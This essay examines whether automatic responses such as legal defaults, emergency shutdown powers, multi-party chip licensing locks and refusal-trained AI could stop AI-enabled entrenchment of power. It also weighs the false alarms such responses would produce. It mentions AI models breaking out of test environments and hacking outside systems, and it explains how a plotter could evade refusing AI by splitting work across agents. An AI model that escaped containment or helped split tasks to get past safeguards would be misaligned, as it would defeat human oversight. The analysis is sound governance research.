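On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team meant to modernise government technology and cut waste. The Social Security Administration, which holds personal data on most Americans, soon gave DOGE staff access to its records. Howe describes the legal challenge in *Supreme Court sides with Trump in two DOGE suits*. Two labour unions and an advocacy group sued in February. On 20 March a federal judge in Baltimore temporarily barred DOGE staff from the records. On 17 April the judge extended the bar for the duration of the case, while allowing some access for staff who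 had completed training and background checks. An appeals court declined to suspend the order, but the Supreme Court suspended it on 6 June.

The trial court acted within about a month of the suit, and its order stayed in force for 78 days. That is fast for a court, but data can be copied in much less time. No judge could undo whatever DOGE staff had seen or copied before 20 March, and the plaintiffs argued that no later remedy could make up for the loss of privacy. Noticing the access and suing over it took time, and a rule that barred access until somebody had reviewed it would have protected the records from the start.

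In the later stages, the justices disagreed about whose harm mattered more while the case went on, and a faster court would have faced the same disagreement. The Supreme Court briefly listed the usual criteria for suspending an order and found that they favoured the government. Sauer had argued that the judge's order obstructed critically important work on fraud and outdated systems and amounted to supervising an equal branch of government. Justice Jackson objected in dissent that the government's claim of urgency meant only that it did not want to wait for the litigation to finish.

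Both disputes also show that the Supreme Court can act quickly when it chooses to. In the ballroom case, according to its docket, the government applied on 13 August, and the Court granted a temporary suspension eight days later and issued a full ruling on the eighteenth day. In both cases it acted quickly to let the executive go ahead while the lawsuit continued.

Courts were slower when speed would have hurt Trump. In 2023 the special counsel Jack Smith wanted a trial before the 2024 election on charges that Trump had tried to overturn the 2020 election. Trump claimed immunity, and Sauer, then his personal lawyer, urged the justices to decide "in a cautious, deliberative manner". The justices turned down an early appeal in 2023, agreed in February 2024 to hear the case and ruled that July. The ruling gave Trump broad but not unlimited immunity and came too late for a trial before the election.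 The Justice Department dropped the charges after Trump won. Of the US cases, this one fits premise 3 best, because a decision six months earlier might have let part of the case go to trial.

Enforcement can be slow even after a clear win in court. In *Why federal courts are unlikely to save democracy*, the political scientist Maya Sen wrote in early 2025 that injunctions are better at stopping a government from acting than at making it act. The Trump administration had put most staff of the US Agency for International Development on leave within a week. Sen argued that even if courts later found this unlawful, employees would have taken other jobs and contracts would have lapsed, so the agency might never recover its old form. She also pointed out that a government can respond to a defeat by trying a different version of the policy. In 2017 courts blocked the first two versions of Trump's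 ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, but eventually let a third take effect.

### Legislatures that acted within hours

At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. Police blocked the gates and special forces arrived by helicopter, while members climbed the fences to get in and staff piled furniture against the doors. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 of the 300 members were in the chamber, and all of them voted to end martial law. Soldiers began to leave, and about six hours after the declaration Yoon announced that martial law would end.

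The whole response to Yoon's declaration of martial law in South Korea took six hours. Legislators knew within minutes, because Yoon announced it on television. They took about two and a half hours to convene and a few minutes to vote. Yoon then took about three and a half hours to comply.

Several things made this speed possible. South Korea's constitution obliges the president to lift martial law when a majority of all members of the Assembly demands it, so nobody had to start a lawsuit, draft a bill or wait for a second chamber. Opposition parties already held a majority, and 18 members of Yoon's own party joined them. Most members could reach the building that night. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, attributed the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

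Yoon defended the declaration as a warning to the public about an opposition that had paralysed the government by impeaching officials and cutting the budget, and denied trying to shut down the Assembly. The court unanimously rejected his defence, but took four months over the case. The Assembly's own vote to impeach him failed on 7 December, when most of his party walked out, and succeeded a week later. The emergency vote had only restored the previous state of affairs, leaving open whether Yoon should lose office. South Korea could take longer to decide that because martial law had already ended.

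Peru's Congress acted faster still. Shortly before noon on 7 December 2022, President Pedro Castillo announced on television that he was dissolving it and would rule by decree until a new one was elected. Congress had already scheduled a debate for that afternoon on whether to remove him, so it only had to bring the session forward. About two hours after the speech, it voted to remove him by 101 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions; 87 votes were needed. The armed forces and the police had declared that they would not support a breach of the constitution. Police arrested Castillo that afternoon, and the vice president took office.

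Castillo said that Congress had obstructed his government from the start, and later argued that a speech nobody had acted on could not amount to rebellion. His plan may have failed because no general would carry it out, in which case the speed of Congress mattered less than it seems. Congress's removal power also carries risks. The constitution lets it remove a president for "permanent moral incapacity", a vague phrase that Congress had used in 2020 to remove President Martín Vizcarra over bribery allegations that no court had yet tried. Castillo's removal led to months of protests in which dozens of people died.

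These two cases refute the strong form of premise 3. A legislature can respond within hours if the act is public, its members can meet, and the constitution gives them a simple decision to make. The cases are much weaker evidence about a country where AI has replaced the soldiers. Robots that carried out their orders without hesitation might have kept members of South Korea's National Assembly out of the chamber, leaving them unable to use their power to end martial law with a single vote.

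### A legislature that removed the judges

El Salvador's Legislative Assembly acted just as quickly in May 2021, but on the president's behalf. President Nayib Bukele's party had won a large majority, and the new Assembly first met on 1 May. That evening 64 of its 84 members voted to remove all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. They then dismissed the attorney general. The judges ruled the same evening that their removal was unconstitutional, but replacements took over their offices that night under police escort.

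Bukele and his allies argued that voters had freely given them the two-thirds majority the constitution requires to remove judges, and that the judges they removed had obstructed measures to protect the public during the pandemic. Critics replied that the constitution also requires specific causes set out in law, and that the Assembly had not given the judges a proper hearing. Four months after the removals, the new judges ruled that a president could serve two terms in a row, which the constitution had been widely understood to forbid. Bukele won again in 2024, and in 2025 the Assembly abolished term limits.

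Every institution in this case acted within hours. The court noticed the threat, convened and ruled the same night, but its ruling had no effect because the police and the Assembly opposed it. More warning would not have helped either, since the party had won its majority two months earlier.

| Case | Noticing | Convening or suing | Deciding | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House ballroom | Plan public, demolition without notice | 53 days from demolition to lawsuit; standing later judged unlikely | 109 days to the first injunction | Injunction suspended throughout |
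| Social Security records | Within weeks | Within weeks | About a month | Order in force for 78 days, then suspended |
| South Korea | Minutes | About 2½ hours | Minutes | About 3½ hours |
| Peru | Minutes | Session already planned for that day | About 2 hours | The same afternoon |
| El Salvador (the judges' response) | Minutes | The same evening | The same evening | Never |

### Too slow, unwilling or not permitted

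An institution may fail to stop a seizure of power because it is too slow, because its members do not want to act, or because the law does not let it act. One way to tell whether slowness was the problem is to ask whether an instant decision would have changed the outcome. It probably would have in the immunity case and in the first weeks of the Social Security dispute. It would not have in El Salvador's Assembly, where an instant vote would only have removed the judges sooner, or in the US Congress in 2025, if Carrier and Carothers are right that Congress did not act because its Republican majority acquiesced. In the ballroom case, the Supreme Court majority thought that the law did not permit the courts to act.

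Automation directly addresses slowness by removing the time spent convening and deciding. Whether it could help with the other two depends on the details.

Where the law prevents courts from ruling, the obvious remedy is to change who may ask for a ruling or who must act without one. For example, Congress could forbid the Treasury to release money for a building on federal parkland until an official certifies that Congress has approved the building. Unapproved work could then be stopped without anyone needing standing to sue. A similar rule could automatically freeze an irreversible act until a court has ruled on it. But such a rule would have halted the ballroom even if the government was right about the security risks. Somebody would therefore have to decide on exceptions, and the ballroom litigation shows how much can depend on a single one.

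Unwilling legislators are a harder problem, but an automatic rule can help when they are passive by reversing what happens if they do nothing. Rozenshtein proposes that emergency declarations lapse after 30 or 60 days, so a majority that would rather avoid the subject would have to vote in public to keep an emergency going. Some members who would never have voted to end an emergency might decline to vote to extend it. Automatic lapse would also help a legislature that soldiers had locked out of its building. If South Korean martial law lapsed after 24 hours without the Assembly's consent, a president would gain nothing legally by keeping members from voting, although the soldiers would still have to accept that the declaration had expired.

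The device does little against a majority that actively supports the leader, because that majority will vote for the extension or repeal the rule. El Salvador's Assembly could have abolished any automatic safeguard in ordinary law on the evening it removed the judges. To constrain such a majority, a rule would have to be harder to change than to trigger, and someone outside the majority's control would have to carry it out.

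There is also a democratic objection to overriding unwilling legislators at all. Members who decline to act may have looked at the evidence and concluded that the leader is doing nothing wrong, and voters elected them to make that judgment. An honest refusal can look the same as a complicit one, and an automatic rule would treat them alike. It would also let an earlier legislature overrule the one that voters have chosen since.

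## What a response fixed in advance looks like, and whether a democracy may bind itself

How much an automatic rule constrains later voters depends on its form. A statute can change what happens when officials do nothing, or it can give one official a power to use in an emergency. Engineers can build a restriction into computer chips, and AI companies can train their systems to decline certain work. These forms differ greatly in how much they leave to human judgment when the danger arrives, and philosophers disagree about whether a democracy may give up that judgment.

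### A default that follows a missed deadline

In 1984 Congress rewrote the main US law on hazardous waste, largely because its members no longer trusted the Environmental Protection Agency to write strict rules. The agency's head had resigned the year before in a dispute over the cleanup of toxic sites. The new law banned the dumping of untreated hazardous waste on land, in stages, unless the agency had set a standard for treating it. If the agency had not set a standard for a waste by the last deadline, 8 May 1990, no landfill could accept that waste. Lawyers called this the "hammer". Some wastes with earlier deadlines had a milder default. Landfills that met certain technical requirements could still accept them if the producer certified that it had found no practical treatment.

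Waste producers would normally have welcomed delay by the agency, but under the hammer a missing rule would have been worse for them than a strict one. The agency missed some of the earlier dates, which triggered the milder default, but finished the last batch of standards on the day of the deadline. Another provision ended the temporary permits of existing land disposal sites on 8 November 1985 unless their operators certified that they met certain requirements. Most operators did not, so they lost the right to accept waste, and no official had to rule on them.

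A similar rule could apply to some routes to entrenchment. A legislature might set funding for autonomous police systems to end on 1 March unless an inspector acceptable to both main parties has certified whom the systems obey. Anyone can check whether the date has passed and whether the certificate exists, and a leader who stalls the inspection loses the funding.

This works only if the default takes away something the leader needs. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to withdraw forces from hostilities after 60 days (90 in some cases) unless Congress has approved the operation. President Obama kept US forces in action over Libya in 2011 past that limit. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate that the operation did not amount to "hostilities", because it involved no ground troops, no American casualties and little risk of escalation. The House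 of Representatives refused both to authorise the operation and to restrict its funding. The 60-day limit was clear, but the administration could still dispute whether the operation counted as the hostilities that start the clock.

### An official authorised in advance

California's proposals leave the final decision to a person. In September 2026, after AI models broke out of test environments and hacked outside systems, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. It asked experts to consider a shut-off mechanism but did not yet require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

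The recommendations released on 18 November include two linked measures. Companies would develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). On 7 December state lawmakers introduced a package that includes emergency shutdown plans (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

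Under such a law, officials would not have to find a legal power or persuade a judge before acting, and companies would already have a procedure. Someone would still have to notice the danger and decide that it was an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (2026), a trade blog article, criticises the vagueness of that decision. It points out that California's "emergency" depends on judgment rather than measurement, as does the "serious and immediate danger" in a federal bill that three House members outlined the same week. The article recommends defining observable events, such as a model acting outside its test environment, and naming who decides.

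Vagueness lets an official respond to a danger that nobody described beforehand, but it also lets the official do nothing. The power targets dangerous AI models, not people who use obedient ones, so a plotter's AI might work perfectly and never count as unsafe. A governor could also be tempted to declare an emergency at a company that was merely inconvenient. The proposal still matters for entrenchment because the order would come from a state governor, who is outside the federal executive and whom a president cannot dismiss.

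### A lock on computing power

A technical lock can go further, because it stops a machine without anyone giving the order. The idea comes mainly from work on export controls. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND describe a scheme called offline licensing. A secure part of each AI chip counts how much processing the chip does. When the chip uses up its allowance, it stops working until it receives a new licence with a digital signature that only the licensing authority can produce. The chip can check the signature without an internet connection.

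A legislature guarding against entrenchment would not want one authority to hold the signing key, because that authority could entrench itself. Cryptographers can split a key among several holders so that a fixed number of them must cooperate to sign. Suppose the courts, the two largest parties in parliament, an auditor and an association of state governments each held a share, and a government's largest data centres needed three of the five to sign to keep running. A leader would need to control three holders to keep the machines running against the others' wishes, and a faction would need to control three to switch them off.

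If *n* people hold parts of the key and *m* must sign, an abuser needs *m* holders to keep the chips running and *n* − *m* + 1 to stop them. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1. With five holders, raising the requirement from three signatures to four makes it harder to keep the chips running without consent, but two holders could then shut down a lawful government's computers. The only way to make both abuses harder is to add holders, but a larger group takes longer to coordinate.

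The length of the licence limits how quickly the lock can work. A plotter would start just after a renewal, so a 30-day licence could keep the chips running for 30 days. If the warning time is three weeks, the licence has to be shorter. A two-week licence needs 26 renewals a year. If one renewal in a thousand failed by accident, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be about 2.6%, which may be too high for chips that run hospitals as well as surveillance.

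David Reber, the chief security officer of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued in 2025 that a kill switch in a chip would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. The objection is serious, because whoever stole enough of the keys could disable a country's AI without a military attack. Kulp and colleagues' scheme is less exposed than a remotely operated switch, since the chips need no connection, but a fault in the secure component could still let an attacker defeat it. The lock also has no effect on chips made before it existed.

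### AI systems that refuse

If AI replaces the officials and soldiers who might have refused an order, developers could train the AI to refuse as well. Some companies already try. In January 2026, Anthropic published a document it calls a constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. It also lists a few things Claude should never do, whatever the arguments for them, and one is helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the equivalent document for its models, rules out uses such as mass surveillance and the erosion of participation in civic life.

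*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes a broader rule. Designers should make AI agents refuse seriously illegal acts, and governments should require this, above all for agents that do government work. O'Keefe and colleagues worry mainly about what they call AI henchmen, agents that are loyal to their user and willing to break the law for them. If a president told an agent that followed this rule to plan how soldiers could keep legislators out of the parliament building, it would refuse, much as a lawful officer should.

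Here the model's interpretation of a request triggers the response, so the response is almost instant. One wrong refusal does little harm, because a person can still do the work. But a company instils these rules by training a model on many examples, which makes the model very likely to follow them but doesn't guarantee it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. A plotter could also divide the work among several agents, with one compiling a list of officials, another drafting dismissal letters and a third planning guard rotas, so that no single request would look unusual.

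A rule based on the law is also weak when the legitimacy of the courts is in dispute. An agent that follows the courts would have had to accept the ruling by El Salvador's replacement judges that the president could run again, or decide for itself which judges were legitimate. In its document, Anthropic asks Claude to consider legitimacy as well as legality, including whether power was gained fairly and remains accountable. That covers more cases but leaves more to the model's judgment.

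Above all, refusal works only if the plotter has to use a system that refuses. Anthropic's document covers its general-purpose models but not some specialised ones. A government may also reject a supplier's limits, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic, and buy a system that refuses less from another supplier.

### Promises without a trigger

The main US federal response of 2026 has none of the mechanisms that make the four designs work. On 29 September President Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI division was formerly xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding",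 but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that the parties announced no means of enforcing it.

The accord has no trigger because no auditor's finding obliges a company to do anything in particular. It has no outside executor either, since the findings go to a committee of the company's own board. The government has since added deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to settle control standards and board reviews in January. They had not yet defined which "critical areas" the controls would monitor, according to the Chinese news report *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (IT之家, 2026). To work like the hazardous-waste hammer, a deadline also needs a consequence. The government could have supplied one by suspending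 federal contracts with any company that had no auditor on 1 January.

The administration has reasons for a light touch. Trump said that the models are so complex that outsiders would find them very hard to examine, that the companies understand they must police themselves, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch misuse. The accord also allows its steps to be made law later. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented the accord as companies accepting responsibility for safety. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Newsom's office replied in November that the federal approach lets the fox guard the henhouse.

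The accord was a response to AI models that had hacked other systems, and nobody presented it as a safeguard against a seizure of power. Its signatories would have been the wrong people to rely on for that, because the head of government and the AI companies would be supervising each other. Nonplus ranks an alliance between an elected leader and a leading AI company as one of the two most likely routes to a seizure of power. The arrangement is not evidence that any of the signatories wants to seize power.

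AI companies have also made conditional promises, and how well these have held up has depended on what the companies had to give up to keep them. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, but it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone making biological weapons.

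In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause and said it would delay development only under narrower conditions, including that it led the field. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping unilaterally would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. OpenAI had added a similar exception to its own framework in April 2025. It said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after saying so publicly and checking that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk.

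Kaplan's argument is reasonable on its own terms, since a careful company that drops out may leave the field to careless ones. It also shows the problem with a promise that its maker can revise. The pause was meant for a time when stopping would put the company at a competitive disadvantage, and competition led the company to give it up. Companies can still stop by choice. Rugaber and colleagues reported that OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing sometimes meant not training a model at all. On the day of the accord, though, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

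### Ulysses and his crew

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast, plugs their ears with wax and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made this story the standard image of pre-commitment. Elster defines binding oneself as carrying out one decision now to make it more likely that one will carry out another later. This must involve setting up some causal process in the outside world, so merely resolving to be firm doesn't count.

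Ulysses also chose the right people to enforce his commitment. His crew could row and tie knots but could not hear the Sirens, so their judgment was safe from the song that corrupted his. A company that promises to pause but keeps the power to revise the promise lacks this protection, because the people deciding whether to keep the promise are the ones whose judgment may be corrupted.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that this picture is misleading when applied to a whole society. Ulysses knows on shore what he wants and that the song will derange him, but citizens who adopt a constitution disagree about rights and justice, and keep disagreeing afterward. A later majority that wants to change a rule may have reached a different view through careful argument rather than weakness. Waldron compares this to a person torn between two religious views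 who settles on one, gives a friend the key to a library of opposing books, and later asks for the key back. A friend who refuses is taking sides in an argument the person is still having.

Waldron also objects that a constitutional court does not bind people through a causal process, as Elster requires and as a rope or a timed lock on a safe does. Its judges have to decide what the rule means, and they disagree about it as the citizens do. The people who gave the court this power have therefore handed the later decision to somebody else rather than bound themselves to their earlier one.

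The contrast between a mechanism and a judge partly favours automatic responses. A licence that expires on a set date is closer to Ulysses' rope than any court is. But this advantage lasts only as long as the condition needs no interpretation. If a rule takes effect "when entrenchment is under way", someone has to decide whether it is, and that person becomes the judge. Citizens who support the leader will also see the rule from the start as letting their opponents' fears override their vote, not as protecting them from a moment of weakness.

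Elster came to accept much of this criticism. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he stressed that constitution-makers often aim to bind others and not themselves, and cited the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who thought that people in politics only ever try to bind others. A majority that writes a trigger shortly before it expects to lose office therefore deserves particular suspicion. There would be less reason for suspicion if the rule applied first to the majority that wrote it, or if each newly elected legislature had to readopt it.

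### Limits that keep a choice open

The complaint that the past should not rule the present is much older than Waldron. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and suggested that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. The political theorist Stephen Holmes defends Madison's side in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), arguing that some rules create a power instead of merely limiting it, as the rules of grammar make speech possible. A population cannot govern itself without a procedure for counting votes, a date for elections and some freedom to criticise the government. If one majority abolished these, the next would have no way to express a different opinion.

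This argument supports some triggers much better than others. A rule that keeps an election on its date, or lets legislators meet elsewhere if soldiers close their building, preserves voters' ability to change their minds, including about the rule. A rule that freezes an elected government's budget because an index of democracy has fallen doesn't have the same justification, since voters could still remove that government at the next election.

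Waldron would answer that people also disagree about what democracy requires, so calling a rule a precondition of democracy does not settle who should decide on it. He is right that these requirements are contestable. Judges and politicians argue in good faith about campaign spending, electoral districts and the proper powers of a president, though far fewer defend cancelling elections. The case for binding a democracy in advance is therefore strongest for a short list of acts that nearly everybody would condemn in an opponent, and it weakens as the list grows.

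The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane take the idea further in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011). They propose that a vulnerable young democracy could sign a treaty authorising a coalition of established democracies to intervene, by force if necessary, if someone violently overthrew its elected government. Because that government would have consented in advance, they argue, an intervention would respect the country's sovereignty, and it would not depend on the UN Security Council, where a single veto can block action. The prospect of intervention might also deter a coup.

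Earlier events suggest both the promise and the danger. The Gambia's president, Yahya Jammeh, refused to leave office after losing an election in December 2016, citing irregularities in the count. The following month a regional force led by Senegal entered the country with the support of the newly sworn-in winner, and Jammeh left within days. In Cyprus, a treaty of 1960 let Britain, Greece and Turkey act to restore the island's constitutional order. When a coup backed by the Greek military government removed the president in July 1974, Turkey, which had interests of its own in Cyprus, invaded five days later and cited the treaty. The coup soon collapsed, but Turkish troops occupied more than a third of the island and have never left.

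Neither country could have resisted its neighbours for long. A coalition could hardly offer the same guarantee to the United States or China, the two countries where a lead in AI would matter most.

### Speed and the single decider

In the *Discourses on Livy* (book I, chapter 34), written in the 1510s, Niccolò Machiavelli observes that no ordinary Roman magistrate could do everything alone. The magistrates needed one another, and reaching agreement took time, which was dangerous when a problem could not wait. This is very close to premise 3. But Machiavelli's remedy was the Roman dictatorship. A consul appointed one man to deal with a particular danger, and that man could act without consulting anybody and punish without appeal.

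Machiavelli thought the Roman dictatorship was safe because it was limited. By custom it lasted at most six months, and it covered only the emergency that had led to it. The dictator could not abolish the Senate or change the constitution. Critics blamed the office for Julius Caesar's tyranny, but Machiavelli replied that Caesar had seized the office by force and then used its name. He warned that a republic with no such procedure must either keep its laws and perish or break them to survive, and that breaking them for a good purpose teaches people to break them for a bad one. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has more recently proposed an emergency constitution that likewise gives the executive broad powers but makes them lapse unless increasingly large majorities renew them.

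The procedure was better suited to repelling an invading army than to stopping a consul who wanted to rule Rome alone, because such a consul would probably not have named a dictator to oppose him.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt argued that responses to emergencies cannot be fixed in advance. In *Political Theology* (1922) he wrote that "sovereign is he who decides on the exception". In his view, the law can specify who may act in an emergency, but lawmakers cannot foresee the emergency or what it will require, so somebody must decide without a rule. Schmitt's career is a warning about where that can lead. He joined the Nazi party in 1933 and published a defence of the killings Hitler ordered in 1934.

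Schmitt is right that no list of triggers will be complete, but an incomplete list can still be useful. A rule about postponed elections can catch a coup that postpones one, even if it misses other kinds of coup. And if nobody can define an emergency in advance, that is as good a reason to forbid a ruler from doing certain things in any emergency as to let the ruler decide.

Machiavelli's and Schmitt's position is still a difficulty for the argument from speed. Suppose a legislature needs four weeks to convene, negotiate and vote. One authorised official can avoid almost all of that delay by reading a report in the morning and signing an order by the afternoon. An automatic response saves perhaps a few more hours, and if its trigger has to wait for monthly data, an official who acts on a newspaper report will respond weeks earlier.

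Nuclear weapons policy gives some evidence that governments leave the decision to people even when time is very short. A US president might have only minutes to respond to a missile attack, far less time than anyone expects to have in a seizure of power. Even so, the United States let the president alone order a launch, rather than having warning sensors trigger one. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case an attack killed its leaders, but according to people who worked on it, even that system left the final decision to a small crew of officers in a bunker. Both governments seem to have feared a mistaken launch more than the loss of a few minutes.

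The need for speed is therefore a reason to take the decision away from a slow assembly, but not a reason to prefer an automatic rule to a single official, who could also act quickly. The case for the rule over the official has to rest on the risk that the official is allied with the entrencher, is afraid to act, or uses the power for other purposes. A president who could be trusted with the power to stop an entrencher would also be unlikely to try to entrench themselves.

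## Weighing false alarms against late responses

According to premise 6 of the argument from speed, a wrongly triggered response does less harm than a late one. Most people would agree if the choice were between a month of frozen payments and permanent rule by one person. But attempts at entrenchment are rare, so even a good indicator could produce many more false alarms than true ones. A small model can show how much this matters, though its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

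### A small model

Suppose that a real attempt begins in 0.2% of months, or about once every 42 years. The indicator catches 90% of attempts and misfires in 2% of ordinary months. Over 1,000 months there would be two attempts, and the indicator would catch 1.8 of them on average. It would also misfire in about 20 of the other 998 months. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance *p* that an alarm is real:

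*p* = (0.002 × 0.9) ÷ (0.002 × 0.9 + 0.998 × 0.02) ≈ 0.08

About one alarm in 12 is therefore real. The indicator gives a false alarm in 2% of ordinary months, but there are so many ordinary months that these false alarms outnumber the real attempts.

Whether a country should respond automatically to such an alarm depends on four more quantities. Let *a* be the probability that the automatic response stops a real attempt, and *d* the probability that a deliberative response does. Let *L* be the loss from entrenchment and *C* the cost of a wrongful automatic response. Assume also that people who deliberate recognise every false alarm and do nothing. After an alarm, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *a*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*C* with the automatic response and *p*(1 − *d*)*L* with the deliberative one. The automatic response is better when

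*p*(*a* − *d*)*L* > (1 − *p*)*C*

If *a* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.2, *L* must exceed about 28*C*, because the country would have about 28 wrongful triggers for each attempt that the automatic response stopped but deliberation would have missed.

Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the response. Most people would readily accept 28 mistaken freezes of a computing budget, spread over more than a century, to prevent one permanent dictatorship. But mistakenly removing 28 lawfully elected presidents might leave a country with little democracy to protect.

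The table shows what happens to the threshold when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption changed | *L* must exceed about |
|---|---|
| None | 28*C* |
| Deliberation never works in time (*d* = 0) | 18*C* |
| Likely capture of the executor cuts *a* to 0.3 | 111*C* |
| The indicator catches 50% of attempts, not 90% | 50*C* |
| The indicator misfires in 0.2% of ordinary months, not 2% | 3*C* |
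| Attempts begin in 0.02% of months, not 0.2% | 278*C* |
| The response is a hold that costs a twentieth as much | 1.4*C* |

If AI shortens the warning time, it lowers *d*, because a parliament is less likely to act before entrenchment is complete. It doesn't make alarms more likely to be real or mistakes less harmful. Even if AI made deliberation useless, the threshold would fall only from 28*C* to 18*C*, which is the most that premises 1 and 3 can contribute. Very short warning times would also give the automatic response less time to work. If *d* fell from 0.2 to zero and *a* fell from 0.6 to 0.4, the threshold would still be 28*C*.

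The quality of the indicator, the independence of the executor and the mildness of the response all matter more. If capture cuts *a* to 0.3, the automatic response stops only slightly more attempts than deliberation does, while causing just as many false alarms. If capture cuts *a* below *d*, no value of *L* justifies the automatic response. The figure for the hold assumes that a temporary freeze stops as many attempts as the full response. If the hold stopped only 25% of attempts, *L* would have to exceed about 11*C* to justify it.

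The assumption that deliberation catches every false alarm favors deliberation, because a frightened parliament could also act on one. If it acted on a quarter of false alarms, and in those cases did as much harm as the automatic response, the threshold would fall from 28*C* to 21*C*.

On the other hand, a 90% catch rate is probably too high an estimate for the indicator. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tried them on ten incidents. The criteria escalated five, produced a lesser alert for two and discarded three, including an alleged plot involving the poison ricin. Gomez and colleagues found similar gaps in existing law. Under California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced AI models, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system)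 counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Ten incidents are too few to give a catch rate, and none was an attempt at entrenchment. But the criteria discarded three incidents even though they were designed to catch serious cases and nobody was trying to evade them, as a plotter would.

### If the loss is almost unlimited

Someone who takes the danger seriously may reply that none of these thresholds matters, because *L* is almost unlimited. Entrenchment backed by AI could last for centuries and affect everyone alive during that time. If *L* were a million times *C*, an automatic response would be worthwhile even if only one alarm in 100,000 were real. This reply is strong when the response is mild and easy to undo, such as a two-week pause in a computing contract, because the damage is limited and a large enough *L* will outweigh it.

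This argument is much weaker when the response is drastic, because then *C* may grow along with *L*. Suppose a wrongful response has a probability *q* of itself ending in entrenchment. Officers who suspend an elected president by mistake might refuse to hand power back, or the president might use the mistake as a reason to rule by emergency decree. *C* is then at least *qL*, so *L* cancels out of the inequality. With the original numbers, the automatic response is worse whenever *q* is above about 3.6%, however large *L* is. If capture has cut *a* to 0.3, the limit is about 0.9%. Nobody knows the true value of *q*, but a risk of a few percent is quite believable for a measure that removes a head of government.

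A very large *L* also makes the full response better than deliberation, but not necessarily better than a hold. If the hold stops as many attempts as the full response, the hold is better at any value of *L*, because its mistakes do less harm. If the hold stops 50% of attempts and the full response stops 60%, the full response is better only when *L* exceeds about 105*C*.

Another difficulty is that anyone can make the same calculation. A president who feared that the opposition would entrench itself could multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss and conclude that the next election must be cancelled. Nearly every usurper claims to be preventing something worse, and if a large enough *L* justified any measure at any probability, it would justify their seizures of power.

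Finally, a long run of false alarms would probably make the response less effective. On the numbers above, the public would see an average of 11 false alarms before the first true one, about one every four years. By then legislators might have repealed the rule, and officials might have learned to ignore it. Gomez and colleagues point out that some harms are so continuous that a trigger based on them would always be on, which would make escalation meaningless. False alarms every few years could have a similar effect.

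### Nuclear early warning

Nuclear early warning is the clearest case where a wrongful response would do as much harm as it is meant to prevent, because a mistaken launch would start a nuclear war. Leaders would also have only minutes to decide.

The US missile warning system routinely produced false indications. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that in the 18 months to June 1980, US command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about things their sensors had picked up or about changes to the sensors. They held another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four of these led to a more senior conference, called a threat assessment. Those four were about a falling rocket body, a Soviet training launch and two computer faults.

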